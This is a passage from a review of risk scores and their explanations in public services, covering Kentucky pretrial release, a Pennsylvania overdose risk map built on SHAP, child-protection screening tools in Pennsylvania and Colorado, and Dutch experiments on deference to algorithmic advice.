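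None of the Kentucky evaluations tested whether requiring written reasons would have kept judges following the presumption. The requirement would have made departures more work in short hearings, and some judges would have released more people to avoid that work. That is enforced reliance, though here it would have favoured the defendant's liberty. Judges could also have written the same stock phrase each time, in which case the requirement would have changed little.

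The Kentucky General Assembly's bill *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2026) would have gone further. It would have had pretrial officers release most low- and moderate-risk defendants on lesser charges without asking a judge. To detain someone before trial, a judge would have had to hold a hearing within five days, with a lawyer for the defendant, and find clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. The judge would also have had to give the facts and reasons in writing, and a stock phrase would be hard to defend under that standard. The last action listed for the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 327* (2026) is its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 20 January 2026.

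## An overdose risk map for Pennsylvania health departments

Unlike Kentucky judges, who had to give a reason only when they departed from the presumption of release, county health officials who plan overdose prevention always have to explain their decisions, because they need hospitals, police, emergency services and elected leaders to act with them. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) studied what such officials would want from a risk score. They built a prototype called Rx RiskMap, which colours a map of Pennsylvania by the predicted risk of fatal overdose, and showed it to 11 officials from three county health departments.

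The officials included public health experts, medical staff, and people in finance and administration. They could try the prototype before the calls, and each department then discussed it in a video call of 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers could not record the calls, so three or four of them took notes, which two researchers later sorted into themes.

Nobody used the map for a real decision, and no rule required anyone to follow it, so the study cannot show whether officials would defer to the score. It is more useful as evidence of what they would need in order to defend a score to others.

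### From prescriptions to a patient's score

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database that records each prescription for a controlled drug, including who wrote it and who received it. Many states created these databases to help police investigate drug offences, but nearly all now require doctors to check them before prescribing opioids. Pennsylvania's programme has used simple warning signs, such as a high opioid dose or overlapping prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

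Gellad, Yang and colleagues built the model behind the map to improve on those signs, and they describe it in *Development and validation of an overdose risk prediction tool* (2023). The model estimates a patient's chance of dying from an overdose within six months. The team started with 222 facts about each patient and kept the 20 that mattered most to the predictions, including age, gender, the number of opioid prescriptions and the share of prescriptions the patient paid for in cash. The model adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones.

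The team developed the model on 3,020,748 people, of whom 3,737 died of an overdose within six months, or about 12.4 per 10,000. They checked it on a second group of 2,237,701 people, where it had an AUROC of 0.861. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how often a model gives a higher score to a random person who had the outcome, here death by overdose, than to a random person who did not. This model did so for about 86% of pairs, compared with 76% for Allegheny County's child-protection tool and 50% for a coin toss.

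Deaths are so rare that nearly everyone ranked as high risk survives, even with a model this good. Gellad and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of patients in the top percentile of risk died within six months. In the second group, the top percentile would be about 22,400 people, so it could have included at most 224 of the 879 deaths. At least about three quarters of the deaths were therefore among people with lower scores.

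AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The death rate was 12.4 per 10,000 in the first group and 3.9 in the second. A model that still predicted the first group's rate would overstate the second group's risk about threefold without losing any AUROC, because tripling every score leaves the order unchanged. This may not matter much to a doctor deciding which patients to worry about, but it matters to an official who tells a county's leaders how many deaths to expect.

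### From patients to areas

For the map, Sivaraman and colleagues calculated weekly scores for 2.8 million patients with prescription records between December 2020 and June 2021. They multiplied each patient's estimated probability of death by 10,000, so a score of 12 means 12 expected deaths per 10,000 similar patients. They then grouped patients by home ZIP code or county and calculated each area's average score and the share of its patients whose scores were in the top tenth for the state.

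The two measures can give different impressions of the same area. Suppose all 1,000 patients in one town score 6, while in another town 950 patients score 2 and 50 score 82. Both towns average 6. But if the state's top tenth starts at a score of 20, it includes 5% of the second town's patients and none of the first's. A general campaign might suit the first town, while the second needs someone to contact the doctors of those 50 patients.

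Neither measure shows how many deaths to expect in total. An area with 500 patients and an average score of 20 has one expected death, whereas an area with 20,000 patients and an average of 8 has 16. The first area would still be darker on a map of average scores. An official with a limited supply of naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, would need to know the number of patients as well as the colour. The researchers left areas with fewer than 20 patients in a given week off the map, which protects privacy and stops a few high scores from making a rural area look dangerous.

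The officials liked the map and found it easy to use. Their existing prescription reports could arrive days to months late, and one official said the prototype was more valuable than anything else they had from the prescription data. But an official from a smaller county said the map highlighted only areas the department already knew about, so it seemed better suited to reviewing past trends than to making new decisions.

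Dividing the map by ZIP code was also a problem, because ZIP codes can cross county lines and health departments do not usually plan services by them. Officials suggested using neighbourhoods or census tracts instead, and one wanted to see hospitals on the map to judge how far people would have to travel for help.

### How SHAP divides up a score

For each area, Rx RiskMap had a chart of "Important Variables". The chart was a feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the input variables to show how much each one raised or lowered it. The researchers used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which is based on a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

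A model with two inputs shows how SHAP works. Suppose the model predicts 2 deaths per 10,000 for patients who take neither a high opioid dose nor a sedative, 4 for a high dose alone, 3 for a sedative alone, and 9 for both. For a patient who takes both, SHAP divides the 7-point increase from 2 to 9 between the dose and the sedative. If the dose comes first, it adds 2 points and the sedative adds 5. If the sedative comes first, it adds 1 point and the dose adds 6. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 4 points to the dose and 3 to the sedative. Real models have more inputs, and SHAP usually starts from the average prediction, but the contributions always add up to the difference between the starting point and the score.

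Suppose the patient stops taking the sedative. The prediction falls to 4, and the dose's contribution falls from 4 points to 2, although the dose has not changed. A variable's SHAP value also depends on the other variables, so it can change over time even when the variable stays the same.

The sign of a SHAP value can also be confusing. One official noticed that opioid dosage had a negative value in some areas and wondered how a higher dose could reduce the risk. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that doctors may already take extra care with patients on high doses, which would reduce deaths among them. A simpler possibility is that doses in those areas were lower than usual. SHAP values are relative to a baseline, so lower doses would give dosage a negative value even in a model where higher doses always raise the risk.

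### Why the score stayed the same

Several officials used the chart with a slider that moved from week to week, hoping to see what was "driving" the risk. One saw the leading factor improve and asked, "why isn't the risk score going down?" An invented example with three variables and a baseline of 5 shows how a score can fail to drop even when its leading factor improves.

| | Baseline | Opioid dose | Overlapping prescriptions | Cash payments | Area's score |
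|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 5 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| Second week | 5 | −3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 5 |
| Change | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The variable with the longest bar improved by one point, but two with shorter bars each got worse by half a point. An official who looks only at the longest bar will expect the score to fall.

The patients can change as well. Suppose an area has 100 patients with an average score of 6. A week later, their average has dropped to 5, but 50 new patients have arrived with an average of 8. The area's score is still 6, although the original patients are doing better. Rx RiskMap had a separate "Weekly Changes" chart, with a caption that attributed each change to new patients, departing patients or existing ones. But the chart showed the five variables with the largest percentage change, whether or not they affected the score much. If the share of patients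 with a rare kind of prescription doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, that variable could top the chart while barely moving the score.

SHAP worked correctly in each of these cases, but it explains the level of the score in a given week, and the officials wanted to know why the score had or had not changed since the previous week. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend designing explanations for stability, so that differences between explanations match differences in the score over time and between areas. They note that researchers have paid little attention to this. A simple improvement would be to show officials the bottom row of the table, so they don't have to compare the two rows above it. That would have answered the official's question, though it would still combine changes in patients' prescriptions with changes in who the patients are.

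### Explaining a score to partner agencies

The officials expected to use the score mainly to persuade others, such as local government leaders, police and medical organisations. One official from the smaller county said that many partner organisations had no staff who could handle data. The same official wanted an "elevator pitch" that would get regional leaders to act, and doubted that the score would be worth using if it needed its own explanation.

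A score is hard to interpret on its own. One official imagined presenting an area's score as "12.2 out of 20", but the scale does not stop at 20, and 12.2 would mean about 12 expected deaths per 10,000 patients. Even someone who had seen a demonstration could easily describe the score wrongly. The official thought it would be clearer to say that the score had fallen from 12.2 to 11.8.

Others wanted to compare areas with the average for their own county. The prototype used the state average, so in a county where risk is high nearly everywhere, almost every area would look high-risk. The county average would show officials where to start. Officials also wanted the dashboard to show race and ethnicity, although the model does not use them and officials had mixed views on whether it should. One thought that separate figures for particular groups, such as women or older people, could help make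 the case for programmes for them.

Officials were much more optimistic about maps than about scores. Partner agencies already knew how to read heat maps, and it was easy to copy one into a presentation. Two of the departments also hoped that showing they could use data well would persuade other organisations, particularly hospitals, to share their own data.

An official who presents such a map has to vouch for the model behind it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that good validation results may earn trust more easily than explanations of individual predictions. But they report accuracy for patients, and a model that ranks patients well can still rank areas badly, for example if a more dangerous drug supply has reached only some towns. The officials doubted that a score would be easier to explain than the raw data. An official can report that 12 people died in a ZIP code last year, up from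 7, without needing a validation study to support it.

Some audiences may also misuse the map. A similar project in Rhode Island, which gives overdose forecasts to community groups, makes users sign an agreement not to share the forecasts with law enforcement. Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, explain that the team did not want the forecasts to lead to more policing or profiling of the neighbourhoods concerned. The Pennsylvania officials, by contrast, named law enforcement as one of their intended audiences.

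### People missing from prescription records

Officials in all three departments doubted that prescription records were the right basis for the score. One said "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago". Prescription opioids were a primary cause of overdose deaths in Pennsylvania when the researchers developed the model. Since then, illegal synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, and mixtures of opioids with stimulants, have caused a growing share of these deaths.

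Philadelphia's figures show how much the problem has changed. Opioids were involved in 77% of the city's overdose deaths in 2024, and half of all the deaths involved both opioids and stimulants, according to the Philadelphia Department of Public Health (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that city officials attributed nearly all the opioid deaths to fentanyl. In May 2024, drug checking in the city first detected medetomidine, a veterinary sedative whose arrival a prescription database would not have recorded. Toxicologists found it in 18% of opioid overdose deaths over the rest of that year.

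The model captures some of the risk from illegal drugs. If a patient with a prescription record dies from fentanyl, that death counts in the data, and Sivaraman and colleagues cite evidence that prescription records help predict overdoses from other drugs. The larger gap is people with no prescriptions, who have no scores. One official thought they were at greater risk than the patients in the database because they had no contact with a doctor. A neighbourhood where many people use illegal drugs and few see a doctor may therefore look safe. An official who passed over it because it was pale on the map, despite reports of frequent ambulance calls there, would be showing automation bias.

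Retraining could let the model use stimulant prescriptions, which are already in the database, but it could not add people who are missing from the database. To fill that gap, officials wanted local information from police, emergency services and hospitals, and news such as a change in the drug market or the closure of a treatment facility. One said it would be a game-changer to be able to direct help to people who had survived an overdose, whom no system consistently records.

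More data may improve predictions less than officials hope. *Integrating human services and criminal justice data with claims data*, a study of Allegheny County residents on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, found that the additional records improved overdose predictions only slightly. But everyone in that study was already in the insurance data, so it does not show how much local data would help with people who are in no medical database. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a dashboard could display local data next to the score without combining them into a new prediction. This would leave officials to weigh the two and avoid the need to validate a separate model for every county.

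### The case for thresholds

One official said that if a score passed a certain threshold, "it's easier to tell partners", as long as everyone knew how they could respond. Sivaraman and colleagues take up this idea, suggesting that if validation shows the score is better than a few simple indicators, a department may need to define what level counts as high risk, or what percentage fall in the score counts as success.

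With thresholds, partner agencies can agree on a response in advance instead of debating each score when it arrives. An official who sends extra naloxone to one town can also show that any other town with the same score would have received it.

Whether the threshold for high risk is absolute or relative matters when death rates change. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that US overdose deaths fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties. Suppose an updated model lowered every area's score by 12%. With an absolute threshold of 8, an area that had scored 9 would score 7.9 and no longer count as high risk. With a relative threshold, such as the top tenth of areas, the same areas would still be flagged. A relative threshold is convenient for sharing out a fixed budget, but it flags a tenth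 of areas however few people are dying. An absolute threshold avoids this, but it works only if the predicted probabilities are about the right size, which AUROC does not test.

A target for reducing the score would be harder to justify. Early estimates suggest that Pennsylvania had fewer overdose deaths in 2025 than in any year for more than a decade, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. When deaths are falling across the state, a lower score in one county does not show that its programme worked. Areas chosen because their scores were unusually high will also tend to have lower scores next time, even if nobody does anything. To claim success, a department would have to compare those areas with similar ones without the programme.

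The Rhode Island project gives some idea of how people respond to a threshold. Its model flags the 20% of neighbourhoods with the highest predicted risk, which have consistently contained more than 40% of overdose deaths in the following six months. In a randomised trial, community groups could see the flags in some towns but not others. Skinner, Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, tracked which neighbourhoods 36 users clicked on. In the first period, users clicked on 92% of flagged neighbourhoods where the flag was visible, compared with 52% where it was hidden. After adjustment for differences between neighbourhoods, a visible flag made a click up to 2.4 times as likely, but by the fifth period it made no difference.

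The flags also seemed to draw attention away from other neighbourhoods. In the fourth period, users clicked on 7% of never-flagged neighbourhoods in towns where they could see the forecasts, compared with 18% in towns where they could not. Up to 60% of deaths happened outside the flagged neighbourhoods, so this could be harmful if outreach followed the clicks, but the clicks do not show where groups sent their workers. The trial's main purpose was to test whether the forecasts reduced overdoses. The team presented its findings in April 2026, but the announcement of the talk by NDARC, an Australian research centre, gives no results (*Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths*, 2026).

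Threshold lists can also change quickly. Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, followed Rhode Island's 809 neighbourhoods through six rounds of forecasts. The model flagged 7.9% of them every time, 18.7% in several rounds, and the remaining 73.4% rarely or never. The changes may reflect real shifts in risk, which is the main argument for updating forecasts, but they may also reflect small movements around the cutoff. An official who has just persuaded a partner to open a service in a flagged neighbourhood may then have to explain why it is no longer on the list.

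Experienced workers do not necessarily follow a flag. Gray and colleagues held focus groups with 15 staff from the Rhode Island organisations about six months after the dashboard's launch. One said of the state health department's own maps of recent overdoses that "we still go to the same places". Another liked seeing data that confirmed where the team was already working. One group was impressed that the forecasts had flagged a community before the state's figures showed a rise there, but this may have been luck, because the model flags at least one neighbourhood in every municipality.

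A randomised trial is already testing a risk score for individual patients that is linked to a defined response. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes how researchers identify patients at elevated risk and prompt their primary-care doctors through the medical record. The researchers expect results by mid-2027.

### Thresholds, discretion and complementary explanations

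Drawing on the officials' comments, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that thresholds and targets could make a score easier to act on and reduce the work of explaining decisions to partner agencies. They add that rigid policies can lead to mistrust or poor understanding if an agency uses them to enforce reliance on the score. They also argue that explanations that offer "complementary insights from the data" could help officials use their discretion and give them more evidence to show stakeholders.

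The first premise is plausible, but the study's evidence for it is a few remarks about a tool that nobody had used at work. The officials did not try out a threshold or present one to a partner agency.

The second premise comes from child-protection research. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a study of Allegheny County by Kawakami and colleagues, which Sivaraman and Adam Perer also co-wrote. That study gives clearer evidence of forced agreement than of lost trust. None of the 11 health officials had used this score under such a rule. They also plan services as a team over weeks or months, so they may feel less pressure than a call screener handling a family's case. Pressure could still develop if, for example, the state paid for services only in areas that scored above a threshold. A county that wanted to spend the money elsewhere would then have to argue for an exception.

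The third premise is a proposal that the study did not test. The prototype's explanations were feature attributions, which officials found interesting but could not turn into an account they could give to anyone else. Testing the proposal would require comparing officials who have complementary explanations with officials who have only the score, as researchers have done with other kinds of explanation in experiments with civil servants and police.

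A complementary explanation gives officials information beyond the score that they can combine with their own knowledge and show to others. Suppose a town scores 9 and the county averages 6. A SHAP chart might show that overlapping prescriptions added 1.8 points. A complementary explanation might add that most patients with overlapping prescriptions are new to the area and began arriving in March, and that ambulance crews gave naloxone 14 times last month, up from 6. An official who knows that a pain clinic in the next town closed in February can infer that its patients have probably come to this town, and has something specific to discuss with the local hospital.

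The same information could support a decision not to follow the score. If ambulance crews had used naloxone only once in six months, the official could tell partner agencies that the new patients were probably continuing their treatment with new doctors, and send the outreach team elsewhere. With only the score, the official would have had to ask the agencies to trust the official's own judgment over the model's prediction.

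Better explanations should reduce enforced reliance if officials follow a threshold because they lack the evidence to justify an exception. If they follow it because someone counts their exceptions or withholds money, they may still do so even when they understand the case perfectly. The agency would then have to change the rule or the monitoring as well.

Evidence that persuades stakeholders can also mislead them. Sivaraman and colleagues cite research in which data scientists relied too much on misleading feature explanations when they did not know the underlying data well. County leaders will usually know the data even less well. If the map includes a convincing explanation of a town's high risk score, they may be more likely to fund the town than if they saw the score alone, even if the score is wrong.

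### Treating an explanation as a cause

The official who asked why the score had not fallen also asked "what do we need to do to make it change?" The official was treating the variables in the chart as causes of overdoses, but SHAP shows only how the model arrived at its prediction. The model learned which prescription patterns went along with deaths in past records, and a pattern would be equally useful for prediction whether or not it caused the deaths.

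Patients who pay cash for opioids, for example, may be more likely to die because some of them are avoiding an insurer's checks, or because they have no insurance and get little medical care. If the state banned cash payments for opioids, the variable would drop to zero and scores might fall, but both problems would remain. An official who told county leaders that cash payments were causing overdoses would give them a reason to support a useless ban.

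Officials could avoid this by saying that deaths have been more common among patients who pay cash, and by looking for separate evidence on whether a programme works before recommending it. That is less persuasive than naming a cause, so officials who need partners to act will be tempted to name one.

A policy meant to lower the scores could do harm that the map would hide. Suppose county officials see opioid dosage at the top of the chart and press doctors to stop prescribing opioids to high-risk patients. Some of these patients may turn to illegal fentanyl. Patients drop out of the data after six months without a prescription. Losing the highest-scoring patients lowers the area's average, so the map shows the area in a paler shade even though more people there are in danger.

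## Explanation designs tried with child-protection staff

The Pennsylvania health officials mostly saw charts of the variables behind a score. Child-protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado have judged a wider range of explanations, including some meant to show where a score might be wrong.

### What Allegheny's screeners asked for

In the interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, eight of the 13 Allegheny participants wanted to know which factors the tool used and how much each one counted. One screener thought even a list of the top three factors would make the tool feel "collaborative versus telling me what to do". Four participants wanted to know how much each person on a report added to the score, and one of them wondered whether dead relatives counted. Several wanted to remove information from the calculation and see how the score changed.

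An ordinary feature attribution lists the leading factors but does not necessarily show whose records they came from. Suppose a father's time in jail added two points to the risk score and earlier reports about him added one. A screener who knew he had left the family years ago would want to see those three points together, under his name.

### Ten ideas for a better screen

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed ten ideas for changing the tool to 12 of the same workers, nine screeners and three supervisors. They prepared three ideas before their first visit to the office and developed the other seven from what they saw and heard there. They held the sessions during working hours, so many workers did not see every idea.

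| Idea | What workers would get | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Factors used and not used | The main factors behind the score, next to things the tool cannot take into account | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Factors the worker may have missed | A prompt when the worker and the score disagree | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Kinds of risk | A question about whether the tool and the worker predict the same thing | All 5 thought they differ (no rating) |
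| Questions and answers | A tool that answers questions about its score | 4 suggested questions (no rating) |
| Control over inputs | A way to add or remove facts and people | All 8 expected it to help |
| Uncertainty range | A curve of possible scores | Mixed, and most found the drawing unhelpful |
| Unusual cases | A warning that a case differs from past ones, with reasons | Better received than the curve |
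| Similar past cases | The three most similar cases and their outcomes | 6 of 9 found it at least somewhat useful |
| Feedback | The worker's own past decisions and what followed | 4 of 6 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Measuring decisions | A way to compare decisions with later removals and repeat reports | 3 suggested changes (no rating) |

The groups are tiny, and workers were reacting to drawings and descriptions, not to software they had used on a real case.

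Workers liked seeing the factors partly because it would help them dispute the score. One supervisor said that leading factors that had little to do with the case would be better evidence for an override. But a list alone was not enough. When the researchers showed one screener the example of a mother's fourth referral, she asked what was in the reports, because all four could concern the same incident. Another screener wanted to see only unusual factors, since workers have already read the file by the time they run the tool.

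The researchers intended the option to change inputs mainly to help workers learn how the tool works, but workers wanted to use it to correct the score. For example, they wanted to leave out relatives who play no part in the child's life, or discount a father's jail term from ten years ago. Two screeners worried at first that they might not know enough to make such changes or might make biased ones. Workers suggested showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores, with a written reason for the change.

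Those safeguards would help with the county's fear of gaming, but the developers' accuracy tests would still not cover adjusted scores. Adjusted scores may well be better, but the county would have to test them before attaching a default rule.

The curve of possible scores did badly, partly because workers weren't sure what it meant. One screener thought the spread reflected whether earlier reports had turned out to be true, and two supervisors would have just used the peak. A warning about missing information made more sense to workers. One screener remembered a child who had serious behavioural problems but a low score. The child had been treated in another county, so the treatment was missing from the data. A supervisor was less impressed by a warning that a report named no perpetrator, because anyone reading the report would notice that.

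Workers also disagreed about getting feedback on their past decisions. Some wanted to learn from their mistakes, while others feared that managers would use the results against them.

### Why similar cases seemed beside the point

Showing similar past cases is a common way to explain a prediction. Most of the Allegheny workers who considered it saw some use in it, and one screener wanted trends and statistics to back up a recommendation. The study's title comes from a supervisor who strongly disagreed: "I don't care if your neighbor's case is kind of like yours".

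The supervisor argued that a screener needs to know whether this child is safe tonight, and that what happened to another family three years ago cannot answer that question. The researchers' software also measured similarity using administrative records, which leave out most of what a caller says. One screener dismissed the examples because so many other things affect whether a child ends up in care.

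Applied strictly, this objection would rule out the score too, because the tool also bases its predictions on other families' records. But the score draws on thousands of cases, and three examples are a very small sample. Suppose that half of all children with a certain kind of record later enter care. All three examples will be children who entered care about one time in eight, and none will be about equally often. Two screeners assessing equally risky families could therefore see opposite evidence.

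Past outcomes also include the agency's own decisions. If it used to remove children from a certain kind of family too readily, the examples will make another removal look natural. One Allegheny screener warned that similar cases could entrench existing biases in this way, and screeners in Colorado had the same worry.

### The Sibyl test in Colorado

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors from Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a risk score calculated from 461 inputs. Co-author Rhema Vaithianathan had helped develop the score. When three teams tried the score on past cases, they tended to disregard it if it contradicted their intuition, and one team wished it knew how the model had reached the score.

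The researchers designed five displays to go with the score. They dropped the one that showed similar past cases, because screeners said deciding a case by its resemblance to others could lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. They tested the other four with 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists who had no experience in child protection. Participants read real reports with the names changed, each paired with a score and computer-generated family data. They decided whether to investigate and marked which displays had helped.

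| Display | What it showed | Helpful to screeners (73 case reviews) | Helpful to non-experts (75 case reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | How much each factor raised or lowered this score, calculated with SHAP | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | The new score after changing up to four factors | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor distributions | Past children with the same score, and how many entered care | 20.5% | 8.0% |
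| Factor importance | Which factors matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

Participants saw the details page by default, which gave it an advantage. Even so, the gap is large, and it fits what the senior author told MIT for *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*. He said these experts have little interest in how machine learning works and want to know why a prediction differs from their own.

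The sandbox was a what-if tool much like the one that all eight Allegheny workers had welcomed. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had too little time for it and that it helps only someone with a particular question in mind. Allegheny's workers also imagined using their tool to remove an irrelevant relative and pass the corrected score to a supervisor, whereas the sandbox only let participants experiment. And because they had seen only a drawing of their tool, they did not have to find time to use it.

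Parts of the details page confused participants. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the score and could not imagine how that protected a child. The researchers later rewrote true-or-false entries as plain statements, combined overlapping factors and showed only the top ten by default.

Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the displays improved decisions, and could not have, because the family data were invented. The helpfulness ratings also do not show how people used the displays. Screeners and non-experts found the details page helpful about equally often, but non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert could not make sense of a report and deferred completely to the model.

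### One referral, four purposes

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers often design explanations without deciding what they are for. Drawing on more than a hundred projects, it lists five purposes. Developers need explanations to find faults in a model, and policymakers need them to decide whether to adopt it. In individual cases, explanations can help officials decide whether to intervene and how, and help the people affected challenge a decision or change the next one. The paper treats spotting an unreliable prediction as part of deciding whether to intervene, but in child protection these are separate tasks, because staff must still decide whether to visit a family even when the score is accurate.

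Suppose a nursery teacher reports that a four-year-old girl has arrived hungry on six mornings this month. The risk score is 17, and the screen lists four earlier reports and the father's time in jail as the main reasons for it.

To check the prediction, the screener has to find out whether those records are correct and relevant. Opening them, the screener learns that three of the four reports came from one neighbour about one incident, and that the father moved to another state before the girl was born. The screener also needs to know about information the tool had no access to, such as the mother's treatment in another county. If the tool had listed factors without linking them to the records, the score of 17 would have looked well founded.

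**Deciding whether to act.** The screener now has reason to doubt the score, but the girl may still need a visit. Whether she does depends on what the teacher saw, whether another adult is looking after her, and whether a caseworker has visited the home recently. An explanation of the score covers little of this, so the screen would also have to show recent visits and other current information.

**Choosing an intervention.** A caseworker might learn on a visit that the mother has started a job with a shift that begins before breakfast. A free breakfast at the nursery would probably help more than a parenting course, but nothing in the list of factors suggests this. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that such explanations are not truly causal, but they think the leading factors can still suggest where to look. In their example, a supervisor might assign calmer duties to a police officer who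 has a high risk of misconduct after a run of stressful callouts. This approach works better when the factor is recent and someone can change it.

When the mother later appeals and asks why the county came to her home, she needs to know which records staff used, who made the decision and why, and how to correct mistakes. A what-if explanation might tell her that the score would have been 12 without the neighbour's three reports, which she could then dispute. She could do nothing with the information that the score would have been 14 if the father had never gone to jail.

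A person in her position usually needs help finding the useful question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes giving people caseworkers who can suggest what to ask the model, and warns agencies against treating what-if explanations as a cheap substitute for such help. In *Humans in the contestability loop*, researchers worked with social counsellors to design an interface for contesting a welfare-fraud system. Explanations helped the counsellors find grounds for a challenge and talk to clients, but human intervention remained crucial.

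Some problems lie outside all four purposes. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied documents about a model that Rotterdam once used to select welfare recipients for re-examination. They identified five types of hazard and concluded that explanation tools might address only a small fraction of such hazards. For example, some groups were probably overrepresented in the model's training data, which came partly from people whom officials had chosen to investigate, and an explanation of one person's score would not reveal this.

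### Complementary and persuasive explanations

A complementary explanation can give a worker grounds to disagree with the score, while a persuasive one only makes the score more convincing. If a score pointed to the right decision in 70 of 100 referrals, this difference would show up in the other 30, where the score is wrong.

| What the worker sees | Follows the score when it is right (of 70) | Follows it when it is wrong (of 30) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
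|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 60 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| Score with a persuasive explanation | 66 | 21 | 87 | 75 |
| Score with a complementary explanation | 66 | 8 | 74 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement with the score by 12 cases, with no net improvement in decisions. But such an explanation can raise accuracy if workers have been ignoring a good score, so an agency would need to look separately at the cases where the score was wrong.

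The same fact can serve either purpose. "Fourth referral" sounds alarming on its own, but a worker who can open the four reports may find that they all describe one incident. Most lists of factors are also one-sided because they leave out information the tool does not have. The Allegheny idea of listing those gaps next to the factors is closer to a complementary explanation.

Sibyl's details page seems both to have reinforced what screeners already thought and to have helped them spot problems with a score. In 13 of 41 comments on why they trusted a score, screeners said that the score or the explanation matched what they already thought, and in five they cited how many or how few factors the page listed. But in five of 12 comments on why they distrusted a score, they named something specific that the model had missed or weighted wrongly.

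*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a way to measure what a worker gains. If *H* is what the worker already knows and *A* is the new information, the value of *A* to that worker is

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

where *v* measures how good the best possible decisions are with the information in brackets. A very accurate tool can add almost nothing for an expert who already knows what it knows, which was the supervisor's complaint about the missing perpetrator. The formula assumes that people use information perfectly, so it gives the most an explanation could add, and a tired screener may gain less. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies a similar measure and finds that, in one of its examples, explanations on their own offered little that people had not already used.

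In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single recommendation with competing hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. For the hungry four-year-old, the hypotheses might be that the child is neglected or that the mother works an early shift. This would make disagreement easier, but the paper is a position paper and does not test the idea with workers.

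### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments suggest that an explanation can persuade people even when it is not written to do so. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when given a neutral explanation than when given none, but they were no more accurate. The most forceful explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. It found that AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead to worse decisions than systems that only give a recommendation.

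Showing the evidence itself may be safer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations for fact-checking that quoted the relevant evidence and explained how it supported the AI's verdict. Participants who saw them followed wrong advice no more often than those who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that people could spot flaws more easily when they can see the evidence, but warn that selectively chosen evidence could be highly persuasive.

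None of these experiments involved officials making public decisions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a predictive-policing study with 12 police experts and 180 lay users, comes closer. Participants often showed confirmation bias, and no form of explanation helped them trust the system appropriately. The study compared different forms of explanation, but nobody seems to have tested complementary explanations against persuasive ones with public-sector staff.

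Allegheny County could run such a test with old referrals from when its tool displayed wrong scores. Screeners would see the score staff saw at the time, and a random half would also get links to the underlying records and a list of what the tool had left out. Researchers could check whether those screeners disagreed more often with the wrong scores than with the right ones. The corrected scores are only estimates, so the researchers would also need experienced workers to review the files.

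Even a useful explanation may go unread. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations that added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Few screeners may click through to the records, so it would be safer for a county to put the most important ones on the main screen.

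## Experiments on advice and explanations with civil servants and police

The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado mostly said which explanations they liked or found helpful. In experiments in the Netherlands, researchers instead gave participants different kinds of advice and compared what the participants did with it.

### Advice from an algorithm or a human expert

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments about teachers' employment contracts. Participants saw a prediction about the teachers, along with signs from other sources that it might be wrong. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that an equivalent prediction came from a human expert. If people defer to machines in particular, they should follow the prediction more often when they think an algorithm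 made it.

| Participants | Algorithm compared with human expert | Advice that matched a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people in the Netherlands | No evidence of extra deference to the algorithm | Not tested |
| 904 people in the Netherlands | No evidence of extra deference | Followed more often |
| 1,345 Dutch civil servants | No evidence of extra deference | No clear difference |

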